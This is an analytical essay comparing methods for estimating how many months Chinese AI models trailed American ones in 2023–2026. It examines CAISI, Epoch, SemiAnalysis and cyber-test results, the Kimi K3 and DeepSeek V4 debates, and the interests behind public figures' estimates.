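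The margin of error grows when a model has taken few tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, gave Kimi K3 a wider interval on a separate score of cyber ability because that score came from one benchmark of 41 tasks. These intervals don't account for the choice of benchmarks, which people dispute far more than the arithmetic. CAISI changed the mix between May and July. When it assessed GLM-5.2, it left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 had been furthest behind, and added a test of building software exploits. The lag of about six months that it found for GLM-5.2 is therefore not based on quite the same tests as the eight months for V4.

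### Epoch AI's seven-month average

Epoch has a longer record than CAISI and a slightly different formula. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and many of the scores come from developers or from public leaderboards. Epoch fits the index to each model's overall score on a benchmark, not to its success or failure on each task. Every benchmark *b* therefore gets two numbers, a difficulty *D_b* and a slope *α_b*, and a model *m* with capability *C_m* has an expected score of

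σ(*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)).

The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. It is steep if they are all about equally hard, because a model that improves a little goes from failing most of them to solving most of them. If they run from trivial to nearly impossible, scores rise slowly as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A lead of ten percentage points therefore represents a much larger gap in ECI points on WeirdML.

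The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two scores fix the scale for all other models. The choice of units doesn't affect a lag in months. If Epoch doubled all the numbers, the gap between two models and the yearly gain would both double, so the lag would stay the same. A tester who only looks for the date when an American model first did as well as a given Chinese one just needs the correct order of the models.

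Even ranking the models correctly is difficult, because the method assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, say outright that one number cannot. They fitted an early version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models and checked how well it predicted them. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained about 81% of the variation on average. The errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If Chinese laboratories also specialise, their models' ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch has collected.

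For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last day when the leading American model was no better. Models within one point of each other count as equal. This gives an average lag of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The scores run from January 2023 to December 2025, so the average does not cover the Chinese models of 2026.

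Measuring the gap every day gives a higher average than measuring it only on release days, because the gap grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model comes out. Suppose Chinese laboratories released a new model every three months, and each one matched the American frontier of five months earlier. The gap would be five months on every release day and almost eight on the day before the next release, with an average of six and a half. A tester who measured only on release days would always report five. CAISI's evaluations work this way, so its figures should tend to be lower than a daily average for the same models.

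The second half of 2025 was one of the long waits. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, scored 146.8. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July, and no Chinese model did noticeably better over the next four months. By 1 December, when DeepSeek released V3.2, seven and a half months had passed since o3's release, and that was the gap.

This result might look different today. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that scores can shift whenever Epoch adds data, because it estimates all the models' scores together. V3.2 was 2.2 points below o3 in the December scores, but only 0.8 points below in a set from May 2026. Under the one-point rule, the later scores count V3.2 as matching o3, so the estimated gap for that day in December would be weeks or months shorter, though neither model has changed.

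Epoch's nearest figure for 2026 is the average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models, which Epoch AI measured from 1 January to 28 May. It had a stricter alternative, though, and a third estimate follows from the size of the gap in points:

| How to decide when an open model has caught up | Average lag |
|---|---|
| The closed model is not significantly better | 4 months |
| The open model's score is higher | 6 months |
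| Divide the average gap of 8 points by the frontier's yearly gain of 14 | 7 months |

The first row is Epoch's headline figure. To get it, Epoch drew random samples from its collection of benchmark scores, refitted the index to each sample, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This low threshold favors the open model. It also makes the lag shorter when scores are noisier, because noise makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. The six-month figure is a better estimate of when open models probably caught up.

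The yearly gain in the last row comes from Epoch AI, which found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate one point takes 26 days, so even the one-point tolerance in the comparison of the two countries can shorten the gap by almost a month. The conversion is accurate only while that rate holds. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that a new Claude model had set a record of 174 points in November 2026, which was above the earlier trend. If the frontier keeps rising faster, a gap of 8 points will equal fewer months.

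Applying Epoch's rule for the two countries to its newer scores gives a gap of five months on 20 April 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. That model scored 151.6, and the first American model it failed to match was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. The five-month gap is near the bottom of Epoch's range for 2023 to 2025, but it is a release-day figure, so an average for the spring would be somewhat higher. The lag can also differ in a single field. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity in October.

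Others start from the new model and look for the first older one that did at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes each open model and finds the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By this count GLM-5.2, which scored 51, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which had the same score. yaroslavvb warns that this is only a backward-looking lag. It does not measure the gap to the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

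### Counting from a landmark

Another approach is to pick a famous model and count the months until a rival matches it. This gives a forward-looking lag that needs no forecast, because it is measured after the fact. But nobody can know the lag for today's best model until a rival catches up.

The best-known figures of this kind come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They think each era needs its own benchmarks, because developers work on a benchmark until scores are close to the maximum, and then everyone loses interest in it. The benchmarks they chose for the early models included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. For today's agents, which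 carry out long tasks on a computer, they used four tests of programming, web research and office work.

For each benchmark in an era, they set the best result to 100, scored the other models relative to it, and took a plain average. Unlike IRT, this method does not estimate difficulty, so a model gets the same credit for a gain on an easy test as for an equal gain on a hard one. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama-2-70B, the first open model to come near the frontier, scored 39.9. Open models closed that gap in July 2024 with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B.

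The figures for the later eras are the ones that people quote:

| American landmark | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Anthropic Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Z.ai GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. In the table the two comparisons happen to coincide, because all three landmarks are American and all three open models are Chinese, though a closed Chinese model could in principle have caught up sooner. The first era provides no evidence about China, because the open model that caught up was American.

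They conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. The 4.8-month lag fits that claim quite well, but the six-month lag for GPT-5.2 fits it less well, and GPT-5.2 was the stronger of the two American models on their own benchmarks. They start the era with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent. That is a reasonable choice, but the halving depends on it, so the trend is not very firm.

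The starting date for o1 matters even more. The 8.5-month lag is measured from the preview version, released in September 2024. OpenAI released the full o1 that December, and R1-0528 later scored within about half a point of it on Epoch's scale. Measured from the full version, the lag would be a little over five months, and it would hardly have fallen between the reasoning era and the age of agents.

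Epoch AI's average lag for open models instead rose slightly, from three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025 to four months for early 2026. Epoch averages the lag over every day, including the long stretches when American models barely improved and open models narrowed the gap. Cloutier and colleagues start each count when an American laboratory has just jumped ahead, which is when followers are furthest behind. Both results can be right, since open models may catch up after each jump faster than they used to while American laboratories jump more often. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 120 days in the one before.

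## Why did estimates in 2026 run from a few weeks to nine months?

In the week or so after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, analysts put it anywhere from a few weeks to six months behind the best American models. They had much the same results but trusted different tests, and K3 was far closer to those models on some tests than on others.

Three American releases help to convert K3's results into time. Anthropic had launched Opus 4.8 seven weeks earlier and Claude Fable 5 a little over five weeks earlier, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol just one week earlier. The first two lags in the table follow from these dates. The next two are scaling01's calculations. (Arena is a website that ranks models by users' votes.)

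| Test | Kimi K3's result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks | Beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 | 5 to 7 weeks |
| Arena, front-end coding | First, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Artificial Analysis index | Third, with 57 points | 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 by trend lines |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 155.5 points | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 by trend lines |
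| Joint British and American cyber tests | Far below the best American models | No figure in months |

### Five weeks or five months

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the scores on the 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of them and lost to Fable 5 on most, so a simple head-to-head count places it between the two. Most of its wins over Fable 5 were by less than 1.5 points. Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with "a noticeable gap in user experience".

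Even that may overstate K3's abilities, because Moonshot chose the tests. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 measure vision or agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to do a job. None covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and they include little serious mathematics.

Arena's users ranked K3 first for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that visitors see. K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. Axios relied largely on these rankings when it announced that America's commanding lead was gone. The rankings are good evidence of what users like, such as which of two web pages looks better, but users can't easily tell which model would do better on a week of difficult engineering.

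K3 scored 57 points on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which combines nine evaluations. That put it behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. scaling01's range of 1.2 to 1.6 months is just the time since Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 launched. GPT-5.5 had come out in April, so treating it as K3's equal would have given a lead of nearly three months, about the same as the trend lines give.

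The preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a much longer lag. scaling01 calculated it from the first results Epoch and Moonshot published. The benchmarks included several in mathematics, where K3 was weaker. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Before those results arrived, scaling01 had estimated K3's ECI score from its Artificial Analysis score, because the two indexes had tracked each other closely in past models. The estimate was 158.3, which was 2.8 points too high. At the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the frontier, 2.8 points equal 2.4 months, which accounts for most of the difference between the two trend-line lags. K3 did worse on Epoch's mix of tests than a typical model with the same Artificial Analysis score. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent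 tasks and short programming problems, where K3 is strong.

scaling01 prefers the ECI because it takes account of how difficult each benchmark is and nobody sets the weights by hand. For a question about general capability, that seems right. But the preliminary score is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At 14 points a year, the top of that interval would shorten the trend-line lag to 3.8 months and the bottom would lengthen it to 7.5. Even the top is longer than the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

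### A wider gap in cyber tests

K3's worst results came from the tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran together in July. One was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for progress towards a working exploit, and the hardest milestone is running arbitrary code on the target. K3 reached that milestone on none of the tasks, while the most capable American models reached it on an average of 20. With partial credit included, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open model until then.

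The agencies also tested K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise completely. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what any of the models could do against a well-protected company.

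K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, because the way K3 was hosted meant the agencies could run only some of their tests. All 41 ExploitBench tasks involve one piece of software, so K3 might do better or worse on a wider set. However, the separate evidence from the simulated network supports the same conclusion.

The agencies gave no lag in months for K3. The nearest figure is in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a July study of the two strongest open models before K3. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months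 it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. It also warns that the four-month gap may not last. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview each brought a big jump in cyber ability in April 2026, and open models may take longer to match those jumps. The Decoder, a technology news site, said K3's results fitted the four-to-seven-month pattern. They are consistent with it, but nobody had run K3 on the 70 short tasks, where open models had looked strongest.

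Nobody is sure why K3 is weaker at cyber tasks than at ordinary programming, even though the two draw on many of the same skills. One hypothesis is that a laboratory cannot teach its model much about hacking by distilling American models that refuse to help with it. Another is that Moonshot included little material on hacking in the training data.

### Public tests and private ones

A developer can raise its model's score on a public benchmark by training the model on the questions. This is called contamination, and the usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions are kept private. If a model does well on public tests and badly on comparable private ones, contamination is a likely cause.

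K3 also did well on a private benchmark, where memorised answers cannot explain its result. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model came second on AA-Briefcase, in which models work through thousands of files to produce spreadsheets and other office documents. Its rating was 1543, just behind Fable 5's 1574 and 727 points above that of Moonshot's previous model.

However, laboratories can now train towards benchmarks in subtler ways than memorising answers. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argues that a laboratory can concentrate on the kinds of ability that benchmarks measure and neglect the rest. Benchmarks tend to measure shallow tasks rather than deep ones. A held-out test of office work would not reveal this neglect, because a model trained hard on office work would be good at it. The score would be accurate for office work but would exaggerate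 how good the model is at everything else.

Some tests cause a different problem because the best models already answer nearly all the questions correctly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, Moonshot's table has K3 at 93.5%, Fable 5 at 92.6% and GLM-5.2 at 91.2%. At scores this high, a difference of a point or two shows very little. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, K3 scored 43.5% and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. An analyst who averages over many tests like GPQA-Diamond will find the two countries close together, whichever is ahead.

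### Effort and test conditions

Today's models usually do better when they spend more computation thinking about a problem. Testers measure this in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort on every benchmark, and ran most of the American models at their maximum settings too. But Mowshowitz thinks K3 typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. If so, K3 would fall further behind under an equal token limit.

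The evidence on cost is mixed. Across Artificial Analysis's whole index, K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. But on AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Prices are also an imperfect guide to the computation used, since each company sets its own.

Token limits do not seem to explain UK AISI's results. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks, then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks. The open models still matched the same American models. However, UK AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

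Scores can also depend on the harness, the program that lets a model run commands, open files and use other tools. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3% with a standard one, so the choice made almost no difference there. The version of a test can matter far more. On AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks, K3 scored 30.8% in Moonshot's version and 53% in Artificial Analysis's. It came first in both, so the order of the models can stay the same even when the two sets of scores can't be compared.

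The evaluators handled refusals differently. In Moonshot's tests, when Fable 5 refused a request under its usage policy, the weaker Opus 4.8 could answer instead, and the result counted as Fable 5's. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. Moonshot's approach is closer to what a customer gets, but the agencies' approach is better for estimating a lead in capability because it comes closer to measuring what the models can do.

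### A gap of three percent

Two of the most quoted figures of 2026 are percentages rather than months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that this was based on Anthropic's best model leading the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March. The other figure is Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 3%, which China Daily reported in October. Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated 15% early in the year and 9% in May.

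A 3% gap in scores can't simply be read as a lag of a few weeks, as K3's results show. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3's 57 points were 5% below Fable 5's 60, and the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the preliminary ECI, K3's 155.5 points were only 2.8% below Fable 5's 160, but the lag was longer, at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

On chess-style rating scales, only differences in points have meaning, so percentage gaps are meaningless. On GDPval-AA, another test of office work, K3's rating of 1668 was 5% below Fable 5's 1760. The 92-point difference implies that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentage gap to 3% but leave the 63% unchanged.

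The China Daily article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months. The article does not derive his figure from the 3%, though a reader might assume a connection.

The same lag in months can also mean a different gap in capability at different times. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that more progress now happens in a month. UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven months, and he suspects the gap in capability stayed about the same. The shorter lag is still the relevant figure for judging how long defenders have to prepare.

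### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4

A similar dispute had followed the release of DeepSeek V4 in April. The tests DeepSeek chose implied that V4 was about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI found a gap of eight months.

DeepSeek and CAISI could agree on every score and still disagree about the lag, because CAISI's results roughly support both estimates, depending on which benchmarks are counted. Three of CAISI's nine benchmarks were held out or about cybersecurity. On those three, V4 averaged 41% and Opus 4.6, an American model released two to three months earlier, averaged 56%. On the other six, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%.

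Critics of the eight-month figure objected that nobody outside CAISI can check results on private tests, and that CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in finding China behind. CAISI replied that it had fixed its suite of tests in advance. That rules out the worst possibility, that CAISI looked at V4's results and then kept the tests on which V4 did badly, but the suite could still favour the kinds of work that American laboratories care about most.

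Comparing CAISI's two held-out tests gives a partial check on its independence. CAISI built PortBench itself, but ARC-AGI-2 came from an outside organisation. If CAISI had designed PortBench to make Chinese models look weak, V4 should have trailed Opus 4.6 by more on PortBench than on ARC-AGI-2. It trailed by 16 percentage points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

The other check is UK AISI's study of cyber ability, which found V4 five months behind on short tasks. On the simulated network, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. UK AISI belongs to an allied government and works closely with CAISI, so this check is not fully independent. But UK AISI used its own tasks, and both results suggest a gap well over two months.

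Given these checks, bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The estimate still depends a lot on the choice of benchmarks. Eight months is best read as V4's lag on a suite that heavily weights its weak points, and two months is its lag on the kinds of test where it did best.

### How analysts read the same results

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute gave the shortest estimate based on K3. He wrote in *China has caught up in frontier AI* that the conventional estimate of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Shen (2026) repeated "a matter of weeks" in the opening sentence of a news story, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, and the phrase spread from there. It fairly describes K3's results on Arena and the Artificial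 Analysis index, but not on the ECI or the cyber tests.

Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had narrowed to perhaps three to five months, from the six to nine previously debated. He also relied on public rankings, including K3's second place on an index from the testing firm Vals AI. He called K3 a true frontier model, but suggested that Chinese laboratories might look stronger than they are because they concentrate on catching up, which is cheaper than finding the next big improvement.

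Mowshowitz put the lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess. He started from the benchmarks, then rated K3 lower because he expected it to do less well in practice. He also considered two stages of training separately. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom he cites, judged that K3 was about eight months behind in pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Mowshowitz thought that Moonshot, partly because of distillation, was closer in post-training, when developers teach the model to carry out tasks. If he is right, tests that depend mostly on post-training will show a shorter lag than tests that depend more on pre-training.

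Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, tried K3 on programming and found it roughly equal to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That would put it 3.5 to 6.5 months behind. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, but Ball's estimate overlaps with that of Lambert, who strongly supports open models.

Four to six months seems the best-supported estimate of K3's lag in general capability at release. The ECI covers the widest range of abilities of these tests, and most estimates by people who used the model or considered more than the rankings are close to its result. But a company choosing a model to design web pages or prepare spreadsheets could reasonably say that K3 was only weeks behind.

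### From July to December

By late November, news reports described Chinese laboratories falling further behind. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to computing power abroad. That would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

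The next day, Ahmed wrote that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". He was warning about what could happen under American restrictions, so the figure does not contradict a measured lag of five months in July. Even without restrictions, the lag would have reached nine months by 5 December if no Chinese laboratory had improved on K3, because the American models closest to K3 on the ECI were nine to ten months old by then.

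Chinese laboratories did release new models in the meantime. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, on 23 November while GLM-5.5 was late. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was available by the start of December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo, a new open model from Amazon, on two coding tests. Ergo is well behind the best American models, so this result doesn't show how many months Kimi K3.1 Pro lags behind them.

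Counting only models that the public could use, K3.1 Pro would have to score above 160 on the ECI to show a lag shorter than about six months. Fable 5, which scored 160, was almost six months old on 5 December. The American record by then was 174.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that none of these figures would settle whether American developers can afford to slow down. For that, one would need to know how the gap would change if they did. Some of what makes Chinese models good comes from American ones, through distillation and other routes, and that part would slow down too. Two Chinese models with the same score, and so the same lag, could respond very differently to an American pause if one owed much more to distillation than the other.

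## What do the figures given by officials and executives rest on, and how have they held up?

Most people hear the American lead given as a number in a speech or interview, and the speaker seldom explains where the number came from. Only three of the twelve statements below came with evidence that a listener could check.

| Speaker | Date | American lead | Basis given | Interest at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
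| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | February 2021 | One or two years | None | Chaired a commission that wanted more research money |
| National Security Commission on AI | March 2021 | No figure, but China "an AI peer in many areas" | None | Wanted more research money |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | January 2025 | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1, about four months older | Opposes most new AI rules |
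| David Sacks | June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | None | As above |
| Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia | November 2025 | "Nanoseconds" | None | Wants to sell chips in China |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | April 2026 | Several months or more | Industry benchmarks | None obvious |
| David Sacks, out of the White House post | June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | None | Opposes most new AI rules |
| Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | July 2026 | About 6 months, in cyber | British and American tests | Wants tighter chip controls |
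| Kai-Fu Lee, head of 01.AI | September 2026 | 6 months | None | Runs a Chinese AI company |
| Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser | October 2026 | About 6 months | Access to chips, with no calculation | Served in the administration that introduced the chip controls |
| Dan Wang, writer on China | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months | None | None obvious |
| Kai-Fu Lee | December 2026 | 6 to 12 months | None | Runs a Chinese AI company |

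(Reporters cut interviews, so some of these speakers may have given reasons that never reached print.)

### Figures without a method

Epoch's record of the gap starts in January 2023, so Schmidt had no such series to quote in February 2021, when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", as PYMNTS reported. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a government advisory body, but his written testimony for that hearing, *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (Schmidt, 2021), gave his views in a personal capacity. He said that his work on the commission had informed them.

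The NSCAI did not estimate the American lead in months or years in the letter that opens its final report. It called China a leader in some applications of AI and took seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States within a decade. Schmidt thought China was five years ahead in e-commerce systems and electronic payments, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). His estimate of one or two years was therefore some kind of average across a much wider field than the language models that testers compare today.

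Sacks is the only speaker in the table who showed how he derived a number of months from a model. Just after DeepSeek's R1 upset the stock markets, he said the model was comparable to OpenAI's o1, "which came out about four months ago", and put the lead at three to six months (interview in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). CAISI later used the same nearest-match method, which Sacks applied to one pair of models.

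Sacks could also have reached a different answer by counting differently. He counted from the preview of o1, but R1 came less than two months after the full version, which was released in December 2024. By SemiAnalysis's count, however, open models took eight and a half months to match even the preview.

In June 2025 Sacks gave the same range without the reasoning, saying "Maybe they're 3-6 months" at an Amazon event in Washington (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House then explained that he meant only AI models and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

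Sullivan put the lead at "probably somewhere in the order of six months or so" and credited it largely to chips, but he gave no calculation. By his figures, reported by The Harvard Crimson, China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, though smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. Converting either percentage into months would require a theory of how computing power affects progress. Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months and American computing capacity at seven times China's, but did not derive one from the other.

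### How a measurement becomes a consensus

Epoch published its average lag of seven months in January 2026. In June, *Chinese open-source is closing in* (mtslive, 2026), from a newsletter on Chinese AI, still quoted that average. It reported Epoch's finding accurately, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for the gap in June 2026. The average is a poor guide to that gap because it covers three years and includes no 2026 models.

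Sacks's estimate stayed in use even longer. In January 2026 PolitiFact checked President Trump's claim to be "leading China by a lot" and found that the lead was real but not comfortable. It reported that experts thought China was just months behind, and it also cited Sacks's June 2025 estimate of three to six months. That estimate was by then seven months old, which is longer than the lead it described.

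In September, Volz and Metz wrote in The New York Times that Western experts "generally estimate" a lead of around six months. They linked to the paper's own 25 June article about Z.ai. The release of Kimi K3 three weeks after that article caused estimates to diverge. The six-month estimate may well have been right in September, but an article from June cannot show that experts still held it.

People can also mistake a result for one skill for a general one. McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations discussion in July that a joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3 "closer to six months behind" in cyber capabilities. He limited the claim to cyber, but the assessment gave no lag in months, and UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months was for older Chinese models. Repeating "six months, according to government tests" therefore leaves out the limit to cyber and credits the assessment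 with a figure it did not give.

Some figures don't trace back to any measurement. DW gave no source or date for its statement that China had once been up to five years behind. In 2021, Schmidt had expressly rejected a figure of that size.

All this matters for how much confidence to take from agreement. Suppose that ten people each estimate the lead with a typical error of three months. If they work independently, the typical error of their average is 3/√10, or a little under one month. If all ten are repeating the same test result, it is still three months. In between, with *n* estimates, a typical error *s* and a correlation *ρ* between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is

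*s* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If the errors in ten estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the average of the ten has a typical error of 2.7 months, only about a tenth less than a single estimate's error. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who talk about the American lead, but it is probably high, since most of them read the same few test reports.

Chan's testimony to Congress in April 2026 is a better example of how to report a result. He said that Chinese models trailed "by several months or more" and that he was relying on industry benchmarks, from mathematics to long agent tasks. The range is only as vague as the evidence, and listeners know what kind of evidence to check.

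### Who gains from which figure

An estimate of a small lead helps people who oppose new AI rules. Sacks told a television interviewer on 8 June 2026 that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported that he was arguing against what he called an FDA for AI, a reference to the agency that approves medicines. He also invests in AI companies, which would bear the cost of such an agency.

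Claiming a narrow lead also helps people who want public money. The NSCAI's 2021 report called for the federal government to double its spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion, and a comfortable lead would have weakened the case for that increase. Several of the commission's members came from large technology companies, including Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which could expect to receive some of the money.

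For chip sellers, a small lead suggests that export controls have failed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the Chinese market was worth $50 billion to the company. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) collected his remarks from about a week in autumn 2025. At a conference in Washington he said of the United States, "we are well ahead today." He then told the Financial Times that China "is going to win the AI race", and later that day issued a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America". No test result explains the change, but President Trump had by then met Xi Jinping and kept the ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. A month later Huang called Nvidia "generations ahead" of China in chips, according to Fortune (2025). A large lead in chips is compatible with a close race in models, but the remark shows how much his answer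 depends on which lead he was asked about.

Chinese companies and their shareholders also gain from a small American lead. When Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, investors valued it at $7 billion. By 17 July it was worth about $65 billion, according to CAISI (2026). The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) linked some of the jumps in Z.ai's share price to the release of GLM-5.2. Kai-Fu Lee promotes Chinese AI by pointing to the small lead and the low price. In September he told Bloomberg that Chinese open models performed as well as the best models of six months earlier at a third of the cost, according to *李开复重磅发声：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

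A president who wants credit for the American lead has reason to call it large, and Trump was still saying "we're beating China by a lot" in June 2026. Investors in American laboratories have reason to do the same, because the laboratories' customers pay several times the price of a Chinese model and expect a better one. People who want tighter chip controls can cite either a large lead or a small one.

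A motive for giving a figure does not make it false. Sacks had a clear motive in January 2025, but his estimate is the best explained in the table. China Daily, a state newspaper, had a strong motive to print a gap of 3 percent, but the number came from Bloomberg Intelligence.

A more useful check is whether a speaker's figure moves with the evidence or with the argument. Between June 2025 and June 2026 Sacks raised his estimate from three to six months to six to nine. A longer lead makes his case against regulation slightly weaker, so the change counts in his favour. (CAISI had published its eight months for DeepSeek V4 five weeks earlier, and he may simply have read it.)

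Sacks's next statement is harder to judge. By 2 July he was calling GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", and he placed it roughly level with GPT-5.5, which was about two months older. CAISI's assessment that month put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, and the Artificial Analysis index put it 3.4 months behind. One test of office work gives his claim some support, since GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were practically tied on it.

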